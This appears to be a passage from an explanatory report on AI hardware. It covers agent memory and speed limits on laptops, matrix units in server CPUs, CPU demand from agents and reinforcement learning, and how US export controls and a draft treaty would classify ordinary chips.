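An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools to do things like search files or run programs. Its record of everything it has read and done also takes up memory. The 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 stores about 131 kilobytes of intermediate results for each token at 16-bit precision. After 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, these results take up 13 gigabytes, more than three times the size of the model's weights at 4 bits each.

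The processor has to read this record as well as the weights to write each new token. For the laptop with 120 GB/s, the limit falls from 30 tokens a second to:

120 ÷ (4 + 13.1) = **7 tokens a second**

Those 17 gigabytes also exceed the memory of a 16-gigabyte laptop. Reading the 100,000 tokens would take a 40-TOPS NPU at least 40 seconds at its theoretical peak, and several minutes at more realistic speeds. Newer models compress the record, so these numbers are closer to a bad case than a typical one. The agent work in Epoch AI's inference index is heavier, with a context of 262,000 tokens per request.

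Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran a small test of agents on the 128-gigabyte Mac and on a server with eight H100s. The agents attempted 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 80 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2. The figures are for the open-weight model MiniMax-M2.5.

| | Mac | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant tasks completed | 14.2% | 16.4% |
| Command-line tasks completed | 37.5% | 39.7% |
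| Time per command-line query | 22.3 s | 2.0 s |
| Energy per command-line query | 6.6 kJ | 2.3 kJ |

The Mac completed almost as many tasks but took 11 times as long. Because both machines ran the same model, the test shows that storing the weights at lower precision on the Mac only slightly reduced the number of tasks it completed. The test doesn't measure how far this model trails the stronger ones available in data centers. The researchers call it a sanity check because it covered only 245 tasks.

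The cost of more ambitious agent work gives an idea of the gap. In an experiment that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox without human help, at about $1,000 per version. A laptop that writes 36 cents' worth of text a day would need about 2,800 days to write $1,000 worth. The comparison is loose, because GLM 5.3 is a different model with different prices and the $1,000 covers reading as well as writing. But even if the estimate is ten times too high, one laptop would need most of a year.

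People with expensive desktops can run an agent overnight on a modest task, and more people will be able to as models shrink. Demanding agent work, where a strong model has to process a lot of text and generate many attempts, will probably stay in data centers for the next few years, because even people who could download the model's weights would usually rent the hardware to run it.

### Training a frontier model

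Training is much harder to spread over home computers, because the machines have to keep exchanging results. In the simplest arrangement, each PC trains a copy of the model on its own examples, and all of them then combine their changes before the next step. For a model with 10 billion weights, one set of changes at 16 bits each comes to 20 gigabytes. Over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second, sending it takes:

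20 gigabytes × 8 = 160,000 megabits, and 160,000 ÷ 20 = **8,000 seconds**, or over two hours

A link of 400 gigabits a second, a common speed for one GPU in an AI data center, can upload the 20 gigabytes needed for each training step in 0.4 seconds. Over 100,000 steps, the uploads alone would take about 11 hours in the data center and about 25 years from a home connection that uploads at about 20 megabits a second. Researchers are studying how to train models across scattered machines.

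Memory would be a problem even with a fast connection. Training commonly needs around 16 bytes per weight, because the computer stores the changes and some running averages along with the weights. The 10-billion-weight model would need about 160 gigabytes, as much memory as ten typical laptops have in total. Splitting the model among ten laptops would create more traffic, since they would have to send each other results, and wait for them, within every step. Chip designers also build NPUs mainly for inference, with low-precision arithmetic that is less suited to training.

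Frontier models are much larger than this, and so are the sites where companies train them. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024 and reached 300,000 H100-equivalents by June 2025. Matching that computing power on paper would take about 15 million PCs with 40-TOPS NPUs, all running at full speed. That is almost a fifth of the AI PCs in Gartner's forecast for 2025, and the slow connections between them would leave most of their capacity unused.

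With anything like current methods, phones and PCs therefore add almost nothing to the world's ability to train frontier models. A good home computer can fine-tune a small open model, which means adjusting its trained weights with a modest amount of new data. Fine-tuning can change how the model behaves or improve it at a particular task, but somebody with a data center has to train the original first.

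## Are data-center CPUs becoming AI chips?

Most data-center CPUs are not turning into AI chips, although AI increasingly affects who buys them and how their makers design and advertise them. Some makers add circuits for AI arithmetic to the CPU so that it can run a model by itself. Others design CPUs to work next to AI accelerators and do the ordinary computing that AI systems need, such as running programs and moving data. A CPU can be very good at this supporting work but poor at AI arithmetic, as is the case with one that has "AGI" in its name.

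### Matrix arithmetic in Intel's server CPUs

Intel added a matrix unit to its Xeon server processors in January 2023, with the Sapphire Rapids generation. Programs control it through instructions called Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX). An ordinary CPU register holds one number and a vector register holds a row of numbers, but an AMX register, called a tile, holds a grid. Each core has eight tiles, and each tile has 16 rows of 64 bytes, enough for 1,024 8-bit numbers. An engine attached to the tiles multiplies the matrices they hold (Intel, 2022).

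To multiply two large grids of 8-bit numbers, a program works through them in blocks:

1. It sets the size of the tiles it needs.
2. It loads a block of 16 × 64 inputs into one tile and a block of 64 × 16 weights into another.
3. A single instruction multiplies the two blocks and adds the 256 results to a third tile.
4. The program loads the next pair of blocks and repeats the multiplication until it reaches the end of the rows. Then it copies the third tile to memory.

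The layer worked by hand earlier, with the weights 5, 6, 7 and 8, took eight multiplications. One AMX instruction does 16 × 64 × 16, or 16,384. A core takes 16 clock cycles to do this, so it completes 1,024 multiply-and-adds per cycle, or 2,048 operations if each multiplication and each addition is counted separately. Intel's older vector instructions do 256 operations per cycle.

Intel's Xeon 6980P, released in 2024, has 128 cores and a base speed of 2 billion cycles a second. Its theoretical peak at 8 bits is:

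128 × 2,048 × 2 billion = **524 TOPS**, or a TPP of about 4,200

That is 13 times the minimum for the NPU in a Copilot+ PC, but only about a quarter of an H100-equivalent and about one ninth of the 4,500 trillion operations per second of Nvidia's B200.

Ordinary software uses none of this. The tiles hold so much data that an operating system may not enable them automatically, according to Intel's *Code Sample*. On Linux, a program must request permission to use them. A database that never requests it would run equally well with AMX disabled. In this respect AMX is more like the 486's floating-point unit, which Intel could switch off, than the SSE2 instructions, which everyday programs came to need.

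Still, every buyer of these Xeons pays for the matrix unit, which occupies 12% of the area of a core and its nearest caches, according to xpu.pub's *Matrix Multiplication Comes to x86* (2026). In *CPUs are Back* (2026), Wong and Patel of the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis write that the unit made the cores of Sapphire Rapids larger, so only 34 would have fitted on a single piece of silicon, down from 40 in the previous generation. Intel had to join four pieces to reach 60 cores. The chip came out years late, though Wong and Patel suspect the delay came from problems with joining the pieces, not from the matrix unit itself.

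### Designs from AMD, Arm and IBM

AMD has so far relied on vector instructions. Its Venice server CPU adds some for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, and one that multiplies grids of single bits. Wong and Patel expect few people to use the single-bit instruction, because single bits are too imprecise for language models.

AMD and Intel have now agreed on AI Compute Extensions (ACE), a way for their x86 processors to do matrix arithmetic with less added hardware. ACE keeps AMX's tiles for the results but takes its inputs from vector registers. With 8-bit numbers, each register holds a 16 × 4 grid, so one instruction does 16 × 16 × 4, or 1,024, multiply-and-adds. The chip can compute the 16 rows of results one after another, using multipliers that the vector unit already has. ACE should therefore enlarge a core by only 3%, xpu.pub estimates. The speed gain is also modest, because a program has to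 copy the results out of the tile one row at a time.

ACE is important mainly because it could spread further than AMX. According to HWCooling's *x86 ACE Instructions*, Intel put AMX only in Xeons, while ACE is meant for everything from servers to notebooks. The article predicts that ACE will appear in AMD's future Zen 7 cores but gives no date for Intel. AMD also describes ACE as a standard for both laptops and data-center servers. If both companies carry out this plan, nearly every new x86 PC and server processor will eventually have matrix instructions, just as all of them now have SSE2.

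According to xpu.pub, Arm and IBM instead let several cores share matrix hardware. It considers this the better design because several programs rarely need the hardware at the same moment, and one that does needs far more speed than ACE can offer. IBM's Telum mainframe processor, announced in 2021, has one AI accelerator for all eight of its cores. A bank can use it to check a card payment for fraud before it goes through. Arm's Neoverse V3 server core, however, has no such shared unit and runs matrix instructions on its ordinary vector units.

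### When running a model on a CPU makes sense

A CPU can suit a small model, or a single user who needs a quick answer, because the data doesn't have to travel to a GPU and back. It may also be the only option, since many servers have no GPU. Tom's Hardware's *Intel and AMD's new ACE CPU extensions* gives these as the main cases for running AI on a CPU. Intel adds that a matrix unit inside the CPU is often simpler to use than a separate accelerator.

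Writing text for one user depends mostly on memory bandwidth, and server CPUs have a lot of it. The AGI CPU, a server chip that Arm announced in March 2026, reads 845 gigabytes a second. For the 8-billion-weight, 4-gigabyte model in the laptop example, the limit is:

845 ÷ 4 = about **210 tokens a second**

The same calculation gave 30 tokens a second for a laptop and 840 for an H100. Generating 210 tokens a second takes about 3.4 trillion operations a second, which a large CPU can supply without a matrix unit.

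CPUs fall behind when the data center batches many users' requests, because arithmetic speed then becomes the limit. Wong and Patel estimate that CPUs are 100 to 1,000 times worse than GPUs in performance and efficiency on AI models. The estimate seems to refer mainly to vector units, and AMX narrows the gap considerably, at least in theory. But they conclude that even with AMX, the CPU ended up in a supporting role. A company might reasonably use spare Xeon servers to sort emails with a small model, but it would not choose them to run a popular chatbot.

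### What the CPU does in an agent's task

The supporting role has grown because of AI agents. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a fault in an online shop's software:

1. A CPU turns the request into tokens and passes them to a GPU.
2. The GPU runs the model, which writes a command to search the shop's code.
3. A CPU runs the search and returns the files it finds.
4. The GPU runs the model again, which reads the files and writes a correction.
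5. A CPU compiles the corrected program, starts a test database and runs the tests.
6. If a test fails, the error message goes back to the model for another attempt.

The GPU does nearly all the matrix multiplication. The searching, compiling and testing are jobs that programmers have run on CPUs for decades, and none of them requires a neural network.

According to AMD's *Running Cloud Agents?*, an agent may perform dozens of these operations for a single request and can start other agents that work in parallel. AMD, which sells CPUs, also points out that the CPU matters more as models get faster. If the model runs for 40 seconds on the GPU and the tools run for 20 seconds on the CPU, the CPU accounts for a third of the time. Doubling the GPU's speed raises that share to half.

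Other CPUs, known in the industry as head nodes, sit in the same server as the accelerators and supply them with data. Wong and Patel list one Vera CPU for every two of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, one Venice CPU for every four of AMD's MI455X GPUs, and two x86 CPUs for every eight of Google's newest TPUs.

The GPU can also use the head node's memory. Vera has up to 1.5 terabytes, enough for more than 110 of the 13-gigabyte records that Llama 3.1 builds up over 100,000 tokens. Vera could store these records while the agents wait for their tools. Its link to the GPUs carries 1.8 terabytes a second in both directions combined. At half that speed, sending one record would take about 15 milliseconds, while recomputing it would mean running all 100,000 tokens through the model again.

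### Reinforcement learning and Microsoft's Fairwater site

CPUs also help train models through reinforcement learning. In this method, the model attempts a task, a program scores the result, and the training software adjusts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. For programming tasks, GPUs generate the attempts and update the weights, while CPUs compile each attempt, run it and check the answer. Wong and Patel also mention mathematical checking and physics simulations as work for CPUs.

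An invented example gives an idea of the quantities. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at each of 1,000 programming problems, and testing an attempt takes one CPU core 30 seconds. If the GPUs need five minutes to write all 64,000 attempts, the cores needed to keep up are:

64,000 × 30 seconds ÷ 300 seconds = **6,400 cores**, or about 47 AGI CPUs

Keeping up with GPUs that write twice as fast would take 12,800 CPU cores. The GPUs can start on the next problems while the CPUs test attempts at the previous ones, but if the CPUs are too slow, untested attempts pile up and the GPUs eventually have to wait. Accelerators are gaining performance per watt much faster than CPUs, so Wong and Patel expect AI data centers to use a growing share of their power for CPUs.

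Wong and Patel see evidence of this at Fairwater, the group of data centers that Microsoft is building for OpenAI. At one site, a 48-megawatt building for CPUs and storage supports a 295-megawatt GPU cluster, a ratio of about 1 to 6. They conclude that the GPUs now need tens of thousands of CPUs to process and manage their data. This is plausible, since 48 megawatts could power at most 96,000 chips like the 500-watt Xeon 6980P, before counting memory, storage and cooling. The ratio is only a rough guide to CPU use, because the smaller building also houses storage and the head-node CPUs are in with the GPUs.

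Arm predicts a much larger shift. The Next Platform's *Arm Comes Full Circle With Homegrown, AI-Tuned Server CPU* reports a calculation by Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas. An AI data center of one gigawatt has about 30 million CPU cores today, and with agents it would need at least 120 million. Arm's reference design fits 8,160 cores into a 36-kilowatt rack, so the power those cores would need is:

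36,000 watts ÷ 8,160 = 4.4 watts per core, and 4.4 × 120 million = **530 megawatts**

Under Arm's forecast, CPUs would use more than half of the data center's power. That estimate counts the rack's full 36 kilowatts, which is generous, but the processors alone, at 300 watts for 136 cores, would need about 265 megawatts. Futurum's *Arm’s $15 Billion CPU Opportunity Hinges on Agentic Data Center Design* also puts the CPU share above half, and suggests Arm's numbers may reflect the unusual needs of Meta, its main customer, which runs large recommendation systems. At Fairwater, the CPU and storage building accounts for 14% of the two buildings' combined power. Arm's forecast goes well beyond what companies are known to have built, and Arm earns money from every core.

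### The server-CPU shortage of 2026

At first, the AI boom hurt server CPU makers. From 2023, cloud companies spent their money on GPUs and used their electricity to run them, and revenue from server CPUs barely grew. Many companies replaced old servers with far fewer new ones to free power for GPUs. AMD advertised that one new server processor could do the work of seven old ones. AI made low power use more valuable, so it influenced CPU design before AI companies bought many extra CPUs.

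Demand for data-center CPUs picked up in late 2025. Wong and Patel reported in February 2026 that leading AI laboratories were running out of CPUs for reinforcement learning and were competing with cloud providers for ordinary x86 servers. Cloud providers also needed more CPUs, partly because AI agents use the internet far more intensively than people do. Intel had unexpectedly run down its inventory and was planning to raise prices across the Xeon range. AMD expected the server CPU market to grow by "strong double digits" in 2026.

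The shortage affected people who had no interest in AI. An AI laboratory and a hospital could now be bidding for the same Xeon, and Intel moved manufacturing capacity from PC processors to server processors. In the memory shortage, manufacturers had switched to types of memory made for data centers, but in the CPU shortage the AI laboratories wanted standard servers.

SemiAnalysis sells research on this market to investors and chip companies, so it benefits from interest in the subject. But Intel took capacity away from its own PC business, which suggests that the demand was real. The demand also seems to have lasted. By August 2026, Arm had doubled its forecast of demand for the AGI CPU to $2 billion over 2027 and 2028, according to Digital Citizen's *Arm AGI CPU Packs 136 Neoverse V3 Cores*. That is still the seller's own forecast, and it is far below the $15 billion that Arm hopes to make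 from these chips by 2031.

### Arm's AGI CPU, Nvidia's Vera and AMD's Venice

Three CPUs from 2026 show how differently companies design for the same customers. The Venice figures are for the version with the most cores, and the last row applies the earlier calculation for an 8-billion-weight model with one user.

| | Arm AGI CPU | Nvidia Vera | AMD Venice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cores | 136 | 88 | 256 |
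| Instruction set | Arm | Arm | x86 |
| Memory bandwidth | 845 GB/s | 1,200 GB/s | 1,640 GB/s |
| Bandwidth per core | 6.2 GB/s | 13.6 GB/s | 6.4 GB/s |
| Vector units per core | two of 128 bits | six of 128 bits | 512-bit instructions |
| Most text for one user | 210 tokens/s | 300 tokens/s | 410 tokens/s |

Arm licensed its designs to other companies for 35 years before it sold its own chip, the AGI CPU. It developed the chip with Meta, and OpenAI is another early customer. The name refers to artificial general intelligence, but when a journalist asked Haas whether it was more than a name, he answered that CPUs would be everywhere and that AI would be part of everything, according to Arm's transcript of the press session (2026).

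The chip is designed to do a lot of ordinary work on little power. It uses 300 watts, or 2.2 watts per core, compared with 3.9 per core for the Xeon 6980P. Part of the saving comes from hardware that Arm left out. In *There's no such thing as an agentic CPU* (2026), Mann, an editor at the technology site The Register, describes the chip as a standard processor with no dedicated accelerators and only minimal vector hardware.

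Arm does list matrix instructions for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers among the chip's features, and The Next Platform calls the core "no slouch" at some AI calculations. With 8-bit numbers, each of these instructions multiplies a 2 × 8 grid by an 8 × 2 grid, which takes 32 multiply-and-adds, or 64 operations. If both vector units in each core complete one per cycle at the chip's normal 3.2 billion cycles a second, the theoretical peak is:

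136 × 2 × 64 × 3.2 billion = **56 TOPS**

This is about the same as the 50-TOPS NPU in AMD's 2024 laptop chips. The Xeon 6980P, a general-purpose server processor, reaches more than nine times as much. Arm's designs for AI data centers use the AGI CPU to coordinate the work and leave inference to accelerators from companies such as Rebellions and Positron.

Nvidia designed Vera mainly to exchange data with GPUs quickly, but AI systems also needed it to run ordinary programs better than its predecessor, Grace. Grace is slow at large programs with many branches. A CPU guesses which way a program will branch so that it can fetch the next instructions early. Once a program is spread over too many regions of memory, Grace loses its record of earlier branches and has to wait for instructions. According to Wong and Patel, this weakness slows AI work on Nvidia's current systems. For Vera, Nvidia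 replaced Arm's core with its own, and it claims that Vera is twice as fast as Grace.

AMD will sell Venice in several versions. The one with 256 cores is for customers who want to run as many programs as possible. The version for AI head nodes has up to 96 faster cores, and AMD will build it with the same 12-core pieces of silicon as its desktop and laptop processors. A shortage of head nodes could therefore reduce the supply of PC chips, and a ban on making that silicon for AI would also stop AMD from making PC processors with it.

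### Is an "agentic" CPU a new kind of chip?

Mohamed Awad, who runs Arm's cloud AI business, says data-center CPUs are becoming AI chips. In *Announcing Arm AGI CPU*, he argues that people used to set the pace of computing because computers spent much of their time waiting for them. Agents run continuously, he says, so the CPU now determines how fast the whole system works. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, similarly argues that agents shouldn't have to wait for the CPU because the GPUs next to it are so expensive.

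Many server CPUs let two programs share a core, so that one can run while the other waits for data. Arm left this feature out of the AGI CPU because the programs would also have to share the core's memory bandwidth. Awad puts the ideal bandwidth at 4 to 6 gigabytes a second for each running program, and the AGI CPU provides about 6.

Mann thinks the new category is marketing. In his view, an agent is a bridge between a model and the applications that people have run for decades, some of which benefit from more memory bandwidth, some from larger caches and others from faster cores. If agents required a particular kind of CPU, he argues, the chips designed for them would be more alike. Vera, for instance, lets two programs share a core and still has 6.8 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth for each program. Arm acknowledges that no single type of processor suits every part of an agent's work.

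The origins of the AGI CPU support Mann. The Next Platform reports that, to get the project moving quickly, Arm started with its existing Neoverse V3 core and a server design it had published in February 2024. Arm's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) instead presents the chip as designed from the needs of agents, not adapted from a conventional server processor. Amazon's Graviton5 and Microsoft's Cobalt 200 also use the Neoverse V3 core. Microsoft sells the Cobalt 200 only for general cloud computing, and Wong and Patel describe its layout as similar to the AGI CPU's. Arm also expects customers to run ordinary business software on the AGI CPU, and Awad told the press that programs written for other Neoverse processors would simply work.

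Benchmarks have not shown which design is best for agents. In May 2026 the website Phoronix tested Vera with a selection of programs that Nvidia apparently considered representative. Mann reports that Vera's average score was 55% higher than the Xeon 6980P's and 10% higher than the AMD Epyc 9575F's. Mann says the Epyc has 128 cores, but it has 64, so Vera had more cores (88) when it scored 10% higher. Vera's lead varied considerably from program to program.

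AMD responded by projecting that Venice would deliver 3.3 times as much throughput as Vera in a 100-kilowatt rack. Later it claimed 20% more performance per core, 2.2 times the throughput per processor and up to 2.8 times as many agents per watt, according to Techzine. Techzine expects companies to define agents per watt to suit themselves. The largest Venice has 2.9 times as many cores as Vera, so 2.2 times the throughput would make each core about a quarter slower than Vera's. The claim of 20% more performance per core therefore probably refers to a version with fewer, faster cores. Arm's claim of more than twice the performance per rack of x86 systems is based on its own estimates.

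In *Agentic AI recasts host CPUs*, Peddie argues that the phrase is partly marketing but describes a real change in how companies build AI systems. This seems right. AI buyers have changed which features CPU designers favor, especially memory bandwidth, low power and fast links to accelerators, but the resulting processors still run ordinary software, often better than their predecessors did. Nobody has yet shown a CPU for agents that is bad at general-purpose computing, and Grace suggests that such a chip would be bad at serving agents too.

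### How a limit on AI chips would affect CPUs

Server CPUs are merging with AI hardware only partly. Intel's Xeons have substantial matrix units, and ACE would give smaller ones to many more processors, but Arm left a matrix unit out of its AGI CPU, which it sells specifically for AI. A regulator who went by product names would restrict the AGI CPU but not the Xeons. Counting matrix arithmetic would give a more sensible result, although current law treats CPUs with matrix units in its own way.

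Agents and reinforcement learning need ordinary software such as compilers, databases and file systems, which mostly doesn't need AI to run. If a treaty closed the GPU building at Fairwater, the CPUs next door could run a hospital's records or a bank's website without any change to the hardware. Inspectors would struggle to tell whether CPUs were being used for AI, since a hall of them looks the same whether it is testing a model's programs or serving web pages.

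AI and general-purpose computing are merging most strongly in demand. AI laboratories buy the same servers as everyone else, in quantities large enough to affect prices and move factory capacity away from PCs. A limit on AI accelerators would reduce those orders, and other buyers would probably benefit sooner than they would with memory, because they could use surplus server CPUs immediately. Later, Arm, AMD and Intel would have less money to develop new CPUs. Arm is counting on AI for most of its planned chip revenue. AMD and Intel kept developing CPUs between 2023 and 2025, when AI was taking money away from server CPUs, so a limit would more likely slow progress in ordinary processors than stop it.

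## Which ordinary chips do AI-chip rules catch?

US export controls on AI chips cover few ordinary chips, mainly the fastest gaming GPUs and some of Intel's server CPUs. They don't cover phones or laptops with built-in graphics. A draft treaty against superintelligent AI would cover many more. It lists NPUs as AI chips, and read literally, its limit for AI data centers would also apply to an office with 793 Copilot+ PCs.

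### How US export controls define an AI chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security first restricted exports of AI chips to China in October 2022. The rule covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that could exchange data with other chips very quickly. Nvidia then designed versions for China with slower links, but the Bureau considered these chips nearly as good for training AI models. A year later, the Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the definition without link speed.

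Chinese companies could still have trained large models on a larger number of slower chips. A lower TPP limit of 1,600 would have made this harder, but it would also have covered discontinued data-center chips and gaming chips, which the government did not want to control. According to CSET, the Bureau added two more tests to avoid this.

One measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Newer manufacturing fits more arithmetic into the same space, so a high density suggests an advanced chip. The area includes the chip's caches but not separate stacks of memory. An H100 has a TPP of 15,840 and about 814 square millimeters of silicon, so its density is about 19.5.

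The other test is whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centers. Regulators look for features such as a very fast connection socket and read the maker's press releases and datasheets. This test spares fast gaming chips that companies could not easily use in data centers to train large AI systems.

Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) gives the thresholds for data-center chips, and CSET explains how they differ for other chips:

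| | Full license | Expedited license for China |
|---|---|---|
| Data-center chip | TPP of 4,800 or more, or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more | TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 to 5.92, or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 to 5.92 |
| Any other chip | Never | TPP of 4,800 or more |

A maker can't avoid the limits by mounting several slower chips on one circuit board, because the rule adds up everything on the board.

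### What changed in 2026

The Bureau amended the controls in January and November 2026, but these thresholds appear to be the same as in 2023.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials judge applications to export chips to China and Macau. Under the 2023 rules, they refused most applications for chips that needed a full license. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, they now review applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, such as Nvidia's H200. Exporting an H200 there still requires a license, but an application is now more likely to be approved.

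In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. A supplier now needs a license to send controlled chips to a data center if it knows that the center will provide more than 12 million TPP (about 758 H100-equivalents) to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule exempts recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies. It also requires licenses for five more countries, including Singapore and Brazil, but excludes US-based companies.

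The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide. The Bureau had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. A year later, the US Government Accountability Office decided that this announcement was a rule and could not formally take effect without a further procedural step (Holland & Knight, 2026).

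Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists four main changes in the November rule, none of which alters the performance thresholds or exempts CPUs. Because of an executive order, the rule calls the chips "Super Intelligence" semiconductors instead of AI semiconductors.

One of the four changes could affect ordinary chips before anyone has measured them. A January 2025 rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) requires factories that make or package advanced processors to presume that a chip is a data-center AI chip unless its designer has official approval or other evidence shows that it isn't. In the original version, one way to overcome this presumption was to show that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, which is true of most phone chips but not of some large laptop chips. The November rule removes some of the ways to overcome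 it, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. A new company's laptop chip can therefore be presumed to be an AI chip until the company proves otherwise.

### The TPP of phones, laptops and gaming GPUs

Advertised speeds need some conversion before they can be compared with the thresholds. Nvidia advertises 3,352 "AI TOPS" for the RTX 5090, its top gaming GPU. That figure is for 4-bit numbers and assumes that the chip doubles its speed by skipping zeros, which TPP does not count:

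3,352 ÷ 2 × 4 = a TPP of **6,704**

The table applies the same method to other chips, using their makers' advertised speeds. The figure for the iPhone chip covers only the NPU. The figure for Intel's Panther Lake, a 2026 laptop chip, covers the CPU, GPU and NPU, which Intel rates at 180 TOPS together. The figure for the AGI CPU is based on the earlier estimate of 56 TOPS.

| Chip | TPP | H100-equivalents | Under the US thresholds |
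|---|---|---|---|
| Apple A17 Pro, iPhone | 280 | 0.02 | Not controlled |
| Arm AGI CPU, servers | 446 | 0.03 | Not controlled |
| Intel Panther Lake, laptops | 1,440 | 0.09 | Not controlled |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 Laptop, gaming laptops | 3,648 | 0.23 | Not controlled |
| Nvidia RTX 5090, gaming desktops | 6,704 | 0.42 | Expedited license for China |
| Nvidia H100, data centers | 15,840 | 1 | Full license |

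The gaming laptop's GPU has more than twice the 1,600 TPP at which controls can begin for data-center chips, but it needs no license because Nvidia sells it for laptops rather than data centers. Panther Lake is 10% below 1,600. A slightly faster successor would exceed that threshold, and the data-center test would then be the main thing keeping an ordinary laptop chip outside the rules.

That test doesn't exempt server CPUs, because their makers sell them for data centers whether the customer is an AI laboratory or a hospital. Arm's AGI CPU falls outside the rules only because it does so little matrix arithmetic.

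### CSET's study of server CPUs

CSET compared more than 900 AI products with the export rules and found that several CPUs appeared to meet the criteria. Thirteen of Intel's Xeons seemed to need an expedited license for China. Three versions of the Prodigy, a CPU from the startup Tachyum, seemed to need a full license, as did Tesla's D1 chip. Tachyum has repeatedly postponed the Prodigy, so the Xeons are better evidence that ordinary products met the criteria.

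The thresholds apply to any chip that meets them, but the Bureau probably did not mean to include CPUs. Its list of chip types to control names GPUs and TPUs but not general-purpose processors. A separate and much broader control on slower chips, which it updated at the same time, does name them. CSET concludes that the Bureau either wanted to leave CPUs out or did not expect them to reach the thresholds for some years.

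CPU makers rarely publish TOPS, so CSET usually had to calculate it from the number of cores, the operations each core does per cycle and the clock speed, as in the earlier example of the Xeon 6980P. For a Xeon with 64 cores running at 3 billion cycles a second:

64 × 2,048 × 3 billion = **393 TOPS**, or a TPP of about 3,150

Intel's Xeon Platinum 8592+, which went on sale in December 2023, is close to this. It has 64 cores and about 1,526 square millimeters of silicon. Intel advertises two relevant speeds, a base speed of 1.9 billion cycles a second and a boost speed of 2.9 billion with all cores busy:

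| Clock speed | TPP | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost, 2.9 billion | 3,041 | 2.0 | Expedited license for China |
| Base, 1.9 billion | 1,992 | 1.3 | Not controlled |

The same processor therefore counts as either a controlled AI chip or an ordinary CPU, depending on which clock speed from its datasheet the exporter uses. CSET used the boost speed wherever it could find one, which is reasonable because the rule is based on the highest speed theoretically possible. But the Bureau had not given any guidance on which speed to use, and CSET urged it to do so. CSET also relied on datasheets and news articles, could not find the area of some chips, and warned companies not to treat its results as legal advice.

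CSET expected more CPUs to cross the thresholds as manufacturing improved and customers wanted faster matrix arithmetic. Intel's next generation fits that forecast. The Xeon 6980P has a TPP of about 4,200 at its base speed and about 6,700 at its all-core boost speed of 3.2 GHz. The higher figure is enough to require a full license.

The status of these CPUs matters more under the November 2026 rule, which covers nearly everything in the controlled category. Chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). At the boost speed, about 3,950 of the 64-core Xeons add up to 12 million TPP. If the Bureau counts CPUs, a data center in Singapore could need a license to run a Chinese company's payroll and websites on 4,000 of them, even if no AI model ran there. The rule's exemption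 for recommender systems would not cover payroll.

Exempting CPUs would also have a drawback for the Bureau, because Chinese companies could run finished models on imported Xeons and save their scarce AI chips for training new ones. Some cloud providers already use CPUs for inference. Alibaba Cloud has advertised fifth-generation Xeons as an alternative to AI chips, and the South Korean company Naver was replacing Nvidia GPUs with Xeons for some applications.

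On the other side, China accounted for 27% of Intel's revenue in 2023, and controls on even a few CPUs could lead Chinese buyers to switch to domestic suppliers such as Loongson and HiSilicon, perhaps before the rules affected the products they buy. CSET did not say which choice the Bureau should make. An exemption for CPUs would leave more ordinary computing unrestricted, but it would need some limit on matrix arithmetic, or companies could build AI accelerators and call them CPUs.

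### Designing chips to stay under the limit

A simpler way for chip makers to keep selling ordinary CPUs is to switch off the circuits that trigger the rule. CSET expected Intel and AMD to do this quickly for the Chinese market. With only its vector instructions left, the 64-core CPU would have a TPP of about 390 instead of 3,150, well below every threshold.

A chip whose AI unit can be disabled is the best case for a policy that restrains AI and spares other computing. The buyer loses the AI function and little else, and the maker doesn't need a new design. But the unit has to stay off. If the maker disables it only in firmware, the low-level software inside the chip, someone might find a way to turn it back on. Destroying a connection on the chip is much harder to reverse.

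GPU makers have several times designed chips to meet export limits. CSET lists six Nvidia products made by disabling links or computing cores. The table includes two of them and a newer gaming card, with TPP calculated from advertised speeds.

| Chip for China | TPP | Threshold just above it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20, data centers | 2,368 | 2,400 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 D, gaming | 4,708 | 4,800 |
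| Nvidia RTX 5090 D, gaming | 4,750 | 4,800 |

All three are within 2% of a threshold. For the gaming cards this works fairly well, because players still get a fast card. The H20 is more troublesome for regulators. TPP doesn't include memory bandwidth, and Nvidia gave the H20 4,000 gigabytes a second, more than the H100's 3,350. The H20 can therefore be faster than the chip it was meant to replace when a model writes text for a single user, although it is far slower at training. A rule based on one measure encourages makers to improve whatever it leaves out. The January 2026 review policy addresses this for license applications by limiting bandwidth, but the basic definition of a controlled processor still relies on arithmetic speed and density.

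### A large office under the draft treaty

The draft treaty on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sets no minimum speed for a chip to count as an AI chip. It defines AI chips as specialized chips "designed primarily for AI computations", such as GPUs, TPUs and NPUs. Hardware not designed for AI may also count if people can effectively repurpose it.

The treaty's limit applies to groups of chips. Any group with more than 16 H100-equivalents, or a combined TPP of 253,440, is a "covered chip cluster". The smallest numbers of ordinary machines above that limit are:

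- 793 Copilot+ PCs with 40-TOPS NPUs, counting only the NPUs
- 177 laptops with Panther Lake, counting all three processors
- 81 of the 64-core server CPUs from the worked example
- 38 gaming PCs with an RTX 5090

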